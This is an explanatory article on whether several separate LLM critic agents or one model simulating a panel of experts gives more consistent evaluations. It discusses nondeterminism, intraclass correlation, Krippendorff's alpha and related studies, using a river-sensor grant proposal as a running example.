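# Several LLM critic agents or one model simulating a panel of experts: which evaluates more consistently?

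## What is being compared, and what does "consistent" mean?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, used to score, rank or criticise a piece of work. Researchers use LLM judges mostly to grade the output of other language models, but the same method works on essays, research papers and grant applications. In a review of the field, *When AIs Judge AIs*, Yu (2025) distinguishes between judges that score one item at a time, judges that compare two items and judges that work through a checklist.

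People who want more than one opinion from such a judge can call the model several times, treat each call as a separate critic and combine the reports. Or they can ask one model to speak for several experts within a single answer. The question is which method gives more consistent evaluations.

A call is one request to a model and the answer it returns. The prompt is the text of the request. For example, the judging template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the model a role and a question with its answer, then asks for step-by-step reasoning followed by a score from 1 to 10. The context is everything the model can draw on as it writes: the prompt, any attached documents, earlier messages, and the part of the answer it has already written. A rubric lists the criteria and explains what each score means. *SAGE* (Varapaev, Chetvergov and colleagues, 2026), for example, turned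 one foundation's grant rubric into 8 criteria, 37 subcriteria and 228 individual checks.

### One proposal, four set-ups

Suppose a university team asks a foundation for £300,000 to build cheap sensors that detect sewage in rivers. The foundation wants a score from 1 to 5 for each of novelty, feasibility and cost.

With a **plain single judge**, the foundation calls the model once, giving it the proposal and the rubric but no instruction to imagine experts. The model returns scores with reasons, for example 4 for novelty, 3 for feasibility and 3 for cost.

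A **one-prompt panel** also takes one call, but the prompt tells the model to answer as a water chemist, then as an electronics engineer, then as an accountant, and to finish with a joint verdict. In *The Multi-Persona Integration Pattern*, Schreiber, White and Schmidt describe a prompt that declares the roles, keeps each to its own field, and requires a synthesis that settles the tensions between them. In an earlier version by Wang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models*, the model chose the experts itself, though the tasks were puzzles and trivia-based writing, not evaluation. Because each new word depends on the words before it, the model writes the engineer's verdict with the chemist's scores already in context, and the accountant's with both. The model can also merge the roles. When Schreiber and colleagues gave five models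 the same medical case and the same four specialists, four kept the specialists in separate sections and Meta's model combined them into one narrative.

With **separate critics and a coordinator**, the chemist, the engineer and the accountant are three separate model calls. Each critic receives the proposal, the rubric and its own role, but not the other critics' reports. Suppose they score feasibility 4, 2 and 3, respectively. A coordinator then combines the three reports into one result. If the coordinator is a short program that averages the scores, the result is 3 and no further model call is needed. The coordinator can also be another model, which reads the reports and writes a verdict in a fourth call. That verdict might well agree more closely with the engineer's score than with the average.

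**Separate critics who discuss** start the same way, then exchange reports. The chemist's second call includes the engineer's objection that the battery will last two weeks, not six months, and the chemist's feasibility score drops from 4 to 3. One discussion round adds three calls, making six, or seven with a model as coordinator. The prompts in *Beyond Consensus* (2026) follow this plan for essay scoring, with an initial round, split in some versions between strict and lenient critics, and then adjustment rounds. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, used a similar plan to collect opinions. Five personas answered alone, then in two further rounds each received the complete discussion before replying. Critics can also take turns. In *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), a software framework for conversations between agents, a group-chat manager picks the next speaker and broadcasts each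 message to the rest, so the last speaker has the most information.

| Set-up | What each call receives | Calls for three experts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain single judge | Proposal and rubric | 1 |
| One-prompt panel | Proposal, rubric and all three roles | 1 |
| Separate critics with a coordinator | Critics: proposal, rubric, own role. Coordinator: the three reports | 3, or 4 if the coordinator is a model |
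| Separate critics who discuss once | The same, then also the other critics' reports | 6, or 7 if the coordinator is a model |

In the last two set-ups, the critics can all run on the same model and differ only in their instructions and contexts (a same-model panel), or they can run on different models (a mixed-model panel). A one-prompt panel always runs on a single model. *EconCausal* (2025) uses a simple mixed-model panel. A Google model, an xAI model and a Qwen model each scored the same extracts from economics papers on six criteria, using a scale from 0 to 3, and the researchers averaged the three scores on each criterion. According to *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), however, most current multi-agent systems run on a single underlying model.

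### Why the same prompt can give different scores

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software picks one. If the model gives the score "4" a probability of 55% and "3" a probability of 40%, a judge that samples from those probabilities will return a 3 on many runs. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a less likely token. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely token, so the answer should be the same every time.

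In practice, a model set to temperature zero often gives different answers to the same prompt. The usual explanation comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. A busy server can therefore produce slightly different probabilities from a quiet one, which can change the score when "3" and "4" are nearly tied. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that this batching is invisible to the user. In November 2026, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still counted LLM judging among the practices that wrongly treat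 temperature zero as a guarantee of identical output.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces how rounding differences in the first tokens of an answer can lead reasoning models into different chains of thought. A result in *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) fits this. Yorke had GPT-4.1, as a plain single judge at temperature zero, compare two models' answers to 500 test questions, then repeated the test unchanged. Depending on the instructions, between 17.7% and 21.2% of the outcomes (win, tie or loss) changed on the rerun when the judge reasoned before its verdict, compared with between 2.0% and 7.0% when it gave the verdict alone. The standard verdict-only judge was steadier partly because it called a tie on 43.5% of questions, against 18.5% for the standard judge that reasoned first, and its prompt also left out some other instructions.

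Both kinds of panel write a lot of text before the final score. A one-prompt panel writes it all in one answer, so an early mistake by the chemist can carry over to the engineer and the accountant. With separate critics, the mistake stays in the chemist's report, at least until a discussion begins. This follows from how the set-ups work, not from Yorke's experiment, which had no panels.

### Three meanings of "consistent"

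**Run-to-run consistency** is how closely a system's scores for the same work match across repeated runs of the whole system. For a panel of critic agents, that means rerunning every critic, any discussion and the coordinator, then comparing the final scores.

Measured consistency varies widely among plain single judges. Yorke's default judge changed 21.2% of its outcomes. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, ran two small OpenAI models 50 times on each of 29 tasks and found that preferences flipped 13.6% of the time on average, and 56% of the time on the worst question. The twelve judges in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) agreed with themselves at least 95.5% of the time over five runs at temperature zero. Much of the difference probably comes from how many close calls each test contains. Yorke's judge changed 43.4% of outcomes on questions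 where it had rated the two answers equal, and about 5% where it had a strong preference. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a judging system that outputs the probability that a criterion is met. In five passes over a set of chemistry answers, the system changed its verdict only where its average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5. A river-sensor proposal on the border between 3 and 4 is therefore likely to change score on a rerun, unlike a hopeless one that scored 1.

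Averages can hide this movement. In Yorke's reruns, the overall score shifted by only about one point in 100 because the increases and decreases mostly cancelled out. A foundation could run its judge twice on the same funding round and get the same average score but some different winners.

**Agreement between judges** is how closely different judges score the same work. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, calls this "inter-judge agreement" and distinguishes it from "within-judge stability", which is how closely one judge's scores match across reruns. The two can differ a lot. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, Yorke's GPT-4.1 judge agreed with its own reruns at 0.76, while pairs of judges from different companies agreed at 0.44 to 0.55.

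Agreement among a panel's judges does not show whether the panel will give the same final score again, though the two are easy to confuse. Three critics may disagree sharply over feasibility on every run and still average 3 each time. A panel simulated in one prompt may show three experts in full agreement on one run, then in full agreement on a different score on the next.

**Stability under changes of wording or order** is whether the score stays the same after a change that should not affect it. Yagubyan found that prompts with the same meaning but different wording changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested, and that one of the two judges tended to favour whichever answer came first. Some verdicts change even when the same prompt is rerun, so those changes have to be subtracted before such figures mean much. When Yorke rewrote the criteria to put accuracy first, which changed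 the instructions and not just their wording, 26.9% of outcomes changed, but that was only 6.7 percentage points more than reruns of the two versions would have produced. With panels, order also includes which expert speaks first in a single model's answer and which critic's report the coordinator reads first.

All three are separate from **validity**, which is whether the scores track what they are supposed to measure. A judge that gives every proposal a 3 passes all three tests. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) shows that a judge can be very consistent and still have low validity. Two small, older models, each used as a plain single judge, scored 300 short answers three times each. One gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of the answers and the other on 92.3%. But their correlations with the average of nine human raters were 0.275 and 0.340, even though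 the humans agreed with one another almost perfectly.

Grant review has no such firm reference. Varapaev and colleagues note that no single objective label exists for a proposal, and that earlier studies found low or moderate agreement among human reviewers. Their system showed only fair agreement with the reviews from the original competition (0.29 on a chance-corrected scale). Agreement with a later round of reviews was 0.58, but those reviewers had read the system's drafts before scoring, so they were hardly an independent check. Consistency is easier to measure than validity here, so the two should not be confused.

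### The case for each side

The argument for separate critics depends on their making different mistakes. A critic that is too generous about feasibility will then often be offset by one that is too harsh, and the combined score should vary less than any single critic's. But three calls to one model share the same training and perhaps the same blind spots, and averaging their scores doesn't remove an error that all three make.

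Some evidence suggests that separate calls are less independent than they look. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), models wrote critiques of photographs. Three critiques from separate calls to one model were near-duplicates, with similarity scores between 0.80 and 0.97, where 1 means identical in meaning and human critics scored 0.44. Three critiques written in a single answer overlapped less, at 0.60 to 0.79. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) reports a similar result for simulated website users. When each persona had its own call, nearly all of them clicked on the same thing. A single simulation of the whole group spread its clicks more widely and in most respects came closer to real users. Neither experiment measured whether scores repeat, but they suggest that a same-model panel could be very steady because its members all say the same thing, in which case it would add little to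 a single critic.

One argument for a single model is that it can weigh trade-offs, because it holds all three viewpoints in one context. A better battery, for example, would make the sensors more feasible but also more expensive, and an accountant in a separate call may never learn that the battery is a problem. Another argument is that a single model costs less to run, because each separate critic has to process the whole proposal again and every round of discussion adds to the cost.

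*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* adds a formal point. Take a same-model system, and let one model play each role in turn, with the same instructions and the same visible text at every step. Provided that tools behave predictably and the random choices match, the result is statistically identical to running separate agents. Being "several agents" does nothing by itself, then, if the model is the same. What can make a difference is the instructions and the text that each call receives, and those are exactly what a one-prompt panel changes, since it has one set of instructions and no expert is shielded from the ones before. (The single model in that paper still makes one call per turn, so it is not a one-prompt panel either.)

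Most published studies compare a group of agents with a plain single judge, not with one model simulating a panel. Yu's review covers four well-known systems in which several agents debate or divide up an evaluation. It reports that they outperform single-model judges, mainly in agreement with human raters. Such a comparison both adds expert viewpoints and splits them across calls. If the scores improve, the viewpoints alone might be the reason, and a one-prompt panel would supply those in a single call. Agreement with humans also measures validity, not whether the system would give the same score if run again.

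The closest real counterpart to the river-sensor example is *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026). The study took six proposals to a British research funder, planted flaws in copies of them, and had one open model review them repeatedly. A single judge read each proposal in one pass. A "council" of five personas, including a cost analyst and a methodological sceptic, reviewed it separately and ranked one another's reviews blind, and a chair then wrote the final verdict. Real differences between proposals, rather than noise between runs, accounted for 14% of the variation in scores for the single judge and 11% for the council. A third method, which gave the model a few sections at a time and used no personas, reached 50%. These figures are early, since they come from six proposals and one model family, but they do not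 support the idea that separate personas make scores more consistent. Like the river-sensor example, the study did not include a single call that simulated the same five personas, so whether that would have done better or worse is unknown.

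## How can consistency be measured when there is no correct score?

A foundation has no correct scores for grant proposals, but it can check whether its scoring system is consistent. It runs the whole system several times on each of the same proposals, with no earlier scores in the context. Then it works out how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between proposals and how much comes from rerunning. For a panel, rerunning only the coordinator on one saved set of critics' reports would miss all the variation in the reports.

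### Intraclass correlation

The usual measure of consistency is the **intraclass correlation (ICC)**, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. Say the foundation scores 40 proposals for feasibility, three times each. One proposal might get 3, 4 and 3. The noise variance is the variance of each proposal's scores around their own mean, averaged across proposals. If it is 0.2, a single score typically lands a little under half a point from the proposal's average over many runs.

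The 40 three-run averages also differ from one another, with a variance of, say, 0.67. Part of that is noise that three runs did not average away (0.2 ÷ 3, or about 0.07). The remaining 0.6 is the item variance. Then:

ICC = item variance ÷ (item variance + noise variance) = 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75

An ICC near 1 means that little of the variation in scores is noise between runs, and an ICC near 0 means that nearly all of it is. The 14% that Thorne and colleagues found for their single grant reviewer is an ICC of 0.14, so noise accounts for about six times as much variation as differences between proposals. Differences count as "real" here only if they recur on every run, so a system that consistently repeats the same mistakes can still have a high ICC.

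What counts as noise depends on what the test varies. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested 12 models, each acting as a plain single judge, on 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam. Each model scored every essay three times. Differences between essays and essay topics made up 60.2% of the variation in scores. Another 16.7% came from differences in the judges' overall harshness, 15.3% from particular judges favouring particular essays or topics, and 7.8% from reruns. If the foundation always uses the same judge, only the reruns are noise, and these shares imply an ICC of about 0.91. If it might switch to another of the twelve, the differences between judges are noise too, and the ICC drops to about 0.60.

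Temperature also affects measured consistency. Sunkavalli ran the main experiment at a temperature of 0.7 and repeated part of it at zero. Depending on the judge, the higher temperature caused between 38% and 100% of the variance between reruns, so an ICC is hard to interpret when the temperature isn't reported.

An ICC should be reported with a description of the items, because it depends on how much they differ in quality. Suppose the foundation reruns its judge on shortlisted proposals only, which are all fairly good, and the item variance falls from 0.6 to 0.1. The ICC drops from 0.75 to 0.33, although the judge is no noisier than before. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how large this effect can get for a related statistic, which measures how consistently the lines of a checklist rank a set of answers. In simulations with the judge's error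 rate held at 4.72%, changing how much the answers differed in quality moved the statistic from 0.01 to 0.68.

This is a problem for fixed thresholds such as the one in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), which treats a reliability above 0.7 as acceptable. Zhu argues that such a level shouldn't be read as a property of the judge, because it depends partly on the samples, and asks researchers to report the spread of the items alongside any reliability ratio. Comparing two systems on the same proposals avoids most of this problem.

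### Krippendorff's alpha and weighted kappa

ICC suits numerical scores from repeated runs. For categories, or for several judges with some scores missing, researchers more often use **Krippendorff's alpha**. It compares the disagreement in the data with the disagreement that would remain if someone shuffled the same scores among the items at random:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

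The correction for chance matters most when one verdict dominates. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, give the example of two raters who each use the same label 95% of the time. They would agree on 90.5% of items by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, alpha is about −0.05, slightly worse than chance. In the same paper's data on chatbot comparisons, human judges matched the majority human verdict 82.7% of the time, but their alpha was only 0.478.

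Calculating alpha requires deciding how much each disagreement counts. Every mismatch counts the same for a yes-or-no verdict, but for a score from 1 to 5, a 3 against a 4 should count for less than a 1 against a 5. Alpha has versions for ranked and for evenly spaced scales.

**Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK)** also corrects for chance, but it compares only two sets of scores on an ordered scale. It weights each disagreement by the square of the gap, so a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement. Essay-scoring researchers use it mainly to compare a machine with a human, but it works equally well for comparing two runs.

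The average scores of Sunkavalli's twelve judges ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 points below it, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human scores were nearly the same (0.47 to 0.56), because correlation ignores a constant offset. QWK falls whether a judge is too harsh or too lenient, but reporting each judge's average score along with it shows which.

| Measure | When it fits | What it can hide |
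|---|---|---|
| ICC | Numerical scores from several runs | A low value may come from similar items and not from a noisy judge |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories or ranked scores, any number of judges, gaps in the data | Which judge is out of line |
| QWK | Two sets of scores on an ordered scale | Which of the two is harsher |

### What reruns of single judges have found

Most published figures come from plain single judges. They give a baseline for panels, but they don't show whether a panel would do better.

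Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open-weight models three times each with the same prompts and settings. On MT-Bench, a test in which the judge reads two chatbots' conversations and picks a winner or a tie, alpha was 0.265 for Llama 3.1, 0.507 for a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and 0.563 for Qwen 3. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict all three times on only 61.3% of the comparisons. On a yes-or-no task, deciding whether a summary contradicted its source article, the alphas were higher, at 0.326, 0.628 and 0.788 respectively, but all were still below 0.8, the usual threshold for good agreement. These models are now old and ran at a temperature of 0.6, so current judges may well be more consistent.

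Switching off random sampling makes the runs match. Haldar and Hockenmaier argue that it also makes the verdicts less accurate, but their evidence is weak. On the summary task, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points compared with an average single run, no more than it normally varies between runs. A majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. The main drawback of switching off sampling may be that a majority vote over identical runs can't improve accuracy.

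A newer judge scored far more consistently across reruns. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), a study of how fine-tuning can damage a model's behaviour, used Claude Haiku 4.5 to score short texts from 0 to 10. When the model scored 100 of them three times each at temperature zero, the ICC was 0.977, and 94% of the texts got the same score every time. The sample was deliberately balanced between low, middling and high scores, which increases the variation between texts and so raises the ICC.

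But when GPT-4.1-mini scored the same 100 texts with the same prompt, alpha between it and Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 0.627, and their scores differed by 2.27 points on average. GPT-4.1-mini gave a 0 or a 10 to 81% of the texts, compared with 39% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Rerunning only the Claude judge would not have revealed these differences.

*MÖVE* found the same pattern with judges from three companies. Alpha between them ranged from 0.42 to 0.68 on five measures, and scores for the same text varied two to four times as much between judges as between reruns of one judge. In the worst disagreements, the researchers found that the models applied different standards. GPT-4o Mini marked an answer as unfaithful to its source unless the source spelled out the causal link, while Llama 3.3 accepted a reasonable inference. Rerunning either judge would not reveal this ambiguity in the rubric. A same-model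 panel might not either, since its critics would probably all read the rubric the same way.

### How much does averaging several runs help?

Averaging several runs leaves the item variance as it is and divides the noise variance by the number of runs, provided that the errors in each run are independent. If r is the ICC of a single run and k is the number of runs, the ICC of the average is given by the Spearman–Brown formula:

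k·r ÷ (1 + (k − 1)·r)

A study of space-mission planning shows the formula at work. del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, asked language models to plan an asteroid-mining campaign from GTOC 12, an international contest in trajectory design. A plain single judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked each plan against 26 yes-or-no criteria written by experienced competitors. To test the judge, the team had it score 20 plans five times each. The ICC of a single run was 0.748. For an average of five runs, the formula gives:

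5 × 0.748 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.748) = 3.740 ÷ 3.992 = 0.937

The team reported exactly this figure for the five-run average. Most of the gain comes from the first few runs, since averaging two would give 0.856, three 0.899 and ten 0.967. However, the single-run figure is uncertain because it is based on only 20 plans, and its 95% interval is 0.59 to 0.87.

For the main results, del Campo and colleagues scored each plan only once because they averaged over 100 plans for each model. Scoring once is reasonable for ranking models, but it would be riskier for a foundation, which has to decide on individual proposals.

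A noisier judge needs many more runs. If the foundation started from the 0.14 of Thorne and colleagues' single reviewer, it would have to average about 25 runs to reach 0.80. Yagubyan directly estimated how many runs are needed for verdicts instead of scores. A majority vote needed 11 runs on average to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability, and 15 on the most changeable questions.

Averaging the scores of five critics makes a panel more consistent whether or not the expert roles add anything, so a fair comparison has to give the single model the same number of calls. The gain will be smaller than the formula predicts if the critics share errors.

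Averaging repeated runs also can't remove a bias present in every run. Nine of Sunkavalli's twelve judges reached a reliability of 0.80 with one run, and the other three did with two. Yet on three of four sets of English essays, even the best judge's scores were further from a trained human rater's than a second trained human's were. Rerunning the judges in the GTOC 12 study wouldn't close the gaps between their scores either. One set of ten plans by GPT-5 averaged 15.88 points out of 26 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 19.75 from Gemini 3 Pro and 10.75 from GPT-5 itself.

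### Repeating a score, matching experts and telling good from bad

Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) tested these properties separately on the same material in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*. The material was 18 counselling sessions in Japanese between an AI counsellor and an AI client. In six sessions the counsellor was a model with minimal instructions, in six it was the same model with a structured step-by-step prompt, and in six it was a different model with the structured prompt. Fifteen counselling experts each rated some of the sessions, so that every session got 8 to 10 ratings. Four recent models, each used as a plain single judge, scored every session three times on five scales from 1 to 5.

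The team could then check whether each judge's scores were repeatable, whether they were close to the experts' scores, and whether they distinguished the better counsellors from the worse.

Rerun ICCs ranged from 0.33 to 0.96, depending on the judge and the scale. Gemini 3.5 Flash was steady on two of the scales, at 0.94 for encouraging the client to talk about change and 0.95 for partnership. But over all five scales, its scores differed from the experts' by 1.21 points on average, the largest gap of the four judges. Claude Opus 4.8 was slightly less steady on those two scales (0.86 and 0.90) but had the smallest gap, at 0.60.

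The experts gave the structured version of the first counsellor model a higher overall score than the minimal version, 3.22 against 2.39. GPT-5.5 ranked them in the opposite order (4.14 against 4.61), as did Claude Fable 5 (3.97 against 4.44). Their rerun ICCs on that scale were 0.72 and 0.81, respectively. Someone using either model's scores to choose between the two versions would have picked the one the experts rated lower, and would probably have picked it again on a rerun.

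The experts are an imperfect reference. On four of the scales, the ICC for a single expert was only 0.20 to 0.26, and for handling a client's arguments against change it was 0.03. Those figures measure agreement between different people, so they don't show that the models were more reliable than the experts. A fair comparison would need the same expert to score the same session twice. Averaging nine experts' scores makes the reference much steadier on the first four scales, with a reliability of roughly 0.7 to 0.76 by the Spearman–Brown formula.

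### Scores that only look stable

A judge that gave every proposal a 4 would be useless, but its reruns would still agree 100% of the time. Its ICC would be undefined because both variances would be zero, and that undefined result would at least show that something is wrong.

The ICC can also mislead in less obvious ways when many sessions get the same or nearly the same score. In the counselling study, GPT-5.5 gave exactly 4 for empathy to all 12 structured sessions in all three runs. Its ICC for empathy was still 0.92 because it consistently gave lower scores to the six minimal sessions, and that one coarse distinction was enough to produce a high ICC. Claude Opus 4.8 had an ICC of only 0.33 for handling arguments against change, even though nearly all its scores were close to 4. With so little difference between sessions, even small changes between runs make up a large share of the variance.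 Counting how often each score occurs would reveal both problems.

Squeezing scores toward the middle can also make a judge look more consistent than it is. If a judge moves every score halfway toward 3, so that a 5 becomes a 4 and a 1 becomes a 2, the average change between reruns halves, but so do the gaps between proposals. ICC does not change, because both variances shrink by the same factor. Once the judge rounds to whole numbers, though, many proposals will tie.

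Sunkavalli found signs of squeezing in the Brazilian essays, where the judges scored the weakest fifth an average of 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of this is a statistical artefact, because the essays with the highest human scores include some that their human rater scored too high. A check with two independent human raters confirmed squeezing in two of four English essay sets, but found none in the third and the opposite in the fourth.

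Discussion can make a panel's agreement misleading. Suppose the chemist, the engineer and the accountant score the river sensors 4, 2 and 3 for feasibility, read one another's reports, and all settle on 3. They now agree perfectly, but the chemist and the engineer may have copied the accountant. The three ratings are no longer independent, so putting k = 3 into the Spearman–Brown formula would overstate how reliable their average is. In a one-prompt panel, the ratings are never independent, even before any discussion.

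One way around this problem is to measure agreement between critics using the scores they gave before the discussion, and run-to-run consistency using the final scores from complete reruns. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also treats independence as a separate part of reliability, measured by how strongly the judges' errors correlate, but this requires known answers.

### Checks that need no answer key

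The foundation can also change something and see whether the score responds as it should. It has to score both versions several times to compare any difference between their scores with the ordinary variation between reruns.

**Reordering** is the easiest of these checks, and it should leave the score unchanged. The bias toward the first answer in Yagubyan's experiment came from GPT-4o-mini, which preferred that answer on 21 of 29 questions, more than chance would explain. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17 of 29, which could easily be chance. To test a panel, the foundation would reorder the experts or their reports.

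**Paraphrasing** the instructions should not change the score either. Zhu points out that repeating one prompt measures only the randomness in text generation, so a judge can pass that test and still depend heavily on the wording. Sunkavalli rewrote the rubrics and checked whether the order of judges from harsh to lenient stayed the same. It mostly did in Portuguese (0.89 on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation), but it changed much more in English (0.56). *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* applies a similar check before any comparison with humans. It estimates how much items with the same score differ in underlying quality, and accepts the judge if that estimate varies by less than 10% across wordings of the prompt.

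A fixed set of items also helps when the model changes. When Sunkavalli moved from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, the average essay score fell by 133 points out of 1,000. For four of the five version changes in the study, rescoring 20 essays under both versions would have had at least an 86% chance of detecting the change.

**Planting a flaw** tests whether the score changes when it should. The foundation could make a copy of the river-sensor proposal in which the batteries last two weeks and the budget doesn't cover replacements. The copy deserves a lower feasibility score than the original, even if nobody knows the correct score for either. If the score falls by no more than it varies between reruns, the system has missed the flaw.

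Zhu did something close to this with 210 short science answers. Each had a checklist of ten points, and Zhu deliberately left some of them out of the answers, often adding a sentence on the same topic that did not make the point. Claude Haiku 4.5, as a plain single judge, gave credit for 10.4% of the missing points but denied credit for only 0.1% of those present. Nearly all its errors were therefore too generous, which rerunning it could not have shown. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting a few lines might fix many of them. The method covers only the kinds of flaw that someone thought to plant, and real proposals may have subtler ones.

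A planted flaw should also leave unrelated scores unchanged. Dead batteries make the sensors less feasible but no less novel. If the novelty score falls too, the judge's overall impression is probably affecting its scores on individual criteria, which researchers call a halo effect. In a follow-up test, Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper judges score each criterion in a separate call instead of all five in one answer, and the typical halo roughly halved, from 0.31 to 0.16 on a correlation scale. The test separated criteria, not experts, but a one-prompt panel also writes all its verdicts in one answer, so it may have the same problem.

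## Can one model play the whole panel by itself?

Wang and colleagues published an early recipe for a one-prompt panel in 2023 under the name Solo Performance Prompting.

The prompt contains a short instruction and two worked examples, which lead the model through three stages. First, the model lists the participants, including a leader called "AI Assistant". Next, each participant offers advice from its own field. Finally, the leader writes a draft and revises it in response to the participants' criticism until nobody objects.

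For the river-sensor proposal, the leader might open with a provisional 4 for feasibility, and the chemist and the engineer would comment on that 4 rather than score the proposal themselves. To produce separate verdicts, the procedure would have to be changed so that each expert gives a score before the leader does.

Wang and colleagues tested the recipe on GPT-4 with three kinds of task, none of them evaluation. In one, the model had to write a story containing the answers to several trivia questions. Compared with a plain prompt, the recipe raised the share of correct answers from 74.6% to 79.9% with five questions and from 77.0% to 84.7% with ten. Scores rose from 75.4% to 79.0% on a word-guessing game and from 57.7% to 68.3% on logic puzzles, though asking for step-by-step reasoning without any experts reached 65.8% on the puzzles. GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model did not benefit, and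 the Llama model sometimes listed the participants and then stopped. Scores fell on all three tasks when the prompt fixed the cast as an "AI Assistant" and an "Expert", and longer descriptions of each expert did not improve results.

The paper also reports a small result on consistency. Over three runs of the five-question task at temperature zero, the panel scored 80.0%, 79.8% and 80.8%, and the plain prompt scored 75.6%, 74.4% and 73.1%. The panel looks steadier, but three runs are too few to compare how much the scores vary, and each figure is an average over 100 stories, which can hide changes in the results for individual stories. Wang and colleagues did not compare the panel with separate agents, which they left for future work.

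### Multi-expert Prompting splits the work

*Multi-expert Prompting Improves Reliability, Safety and Usefulness of Large Language Models* (Do, Duong and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which one model plays several experts in separate calls. The model first lists the experts, with a sentence on each, then answers the question once as each expert without access to the other answers. A final call merges the answers, so three experts take five calls. This method is closer to separate critics with a model as coordinator than to a panel simulated in one prompt.

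The merging follows the Nominal Group Technique, a procedure for human meetings in which people write down their ideas alone before the group discusses them and votes. The model lists the points most experts agree on, then lists the points on which they conflict and settles the conflicts. It adds points only one expert made, collects everything that should stay and writes a combined answer. It then picks the best answer from the combined one and the originals. It chose the combined answer more than 90% of the time.

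The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With three experts, GPT-3.5 answered 89.4% of them truthfully, compared with 80.7% for the best rival method, which used one expert. Both the expert roles and the careful merging of answers seem to have contributed to the gain. The model scored 78.4% when it wrote three answers without expert roles and merged them by the same procedure, and 82.4% when it used the three experts but was simply asked to combine their answers. Adding more experts lowered the score, to 85.9% with five and 84.8% with ten.

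In one example, most of the experts repeated a superstition, and only an animal behaviourist said it had no real effect. The combined answer kept that point, which a majority vote would have lost. A coordinator that reads critics' reports could likewise include a flaw that only the engineer noticed.

However, these were old models answering questions, and Do and colleagues measured how truthful the answers were, not whether the models gave the same answers each time. They also didn't try having the model write all three experts' answers in one call, so we can't tell from the experiment whether separate calls were necessary.

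### How different are simulated experts?

A panel adds viewpoints only if the model looks for different things when its role changes. Recent models do this readily. In one experiment in *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026), three models played reviewers from four professional groups, assessing the same AI tool for screening patients for a clinical trial. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the link between the reviewer's profession and which issue came first was 0.93, on a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link). Without the reviewer descriptions, it fell to 0.06. For each profession, the most common priority was the same across all three models.

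Such a strong link between an expert's role and the problems they raise may not be realistic. Real engineers differ from one another, and some worry about budgets. A simulated engineer that always raises engineering problems will make a panel's comments more predictable, but it may resemble a stereotype more than a real engineer.

Roles also affect scores, though less strongly. *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries* (2026), which gave its judges personalities as well as expertise, describes a case in which the same response received different criticisms and scores 0.4 points apart. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) had models judge the relevance of search results with and without a persona. The size of the persona's effect depended on the model, and the changes did not consistently bring the judgments closer to human ones.

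A role can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-Agent Reasoning Systems for Collaborative Expertise Delegation*, gave multiple-choice questions to groups of three simulated experts, each running separately on the same small model. The legal experts got 20.8% of the law questions right, and the next best group, the finance experts, got 19.2%. On business questions, the finance experts scored 1.1 points lower than the mathematicians. The foundation's simulated accountant may therefore pay more attention to the budget than a plain judge would, but be no better at accounting.

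### When one conversation can replace several agents

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* states in Proposition 1 that, for systems that work in turns, one model playing every role is equivalent to a team of agents that all use that model. At each turn, a program chooses the next role, sends the model that role's instructions and the history so far, and adds the reply to the history. The program may also run a tool, such as a calculator, and add the result.

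Suppose one model plays the whole panel in a single conversation. The program inserts the chemist's instructions and the model replies as the chemist, then the program inserts the engineer's instructions, and so on. According to the proposition, this set-up produces the same possible transcripts, with the same probabilities, as separate agents do if three conditions hold. Tools must return the same result for the same input. The choice of the next role must depend only on the visible history and the tools' results. The model must either choose its words by a fixed rule, such as always taking the most likely token, or use the same random draws in both set-ups.

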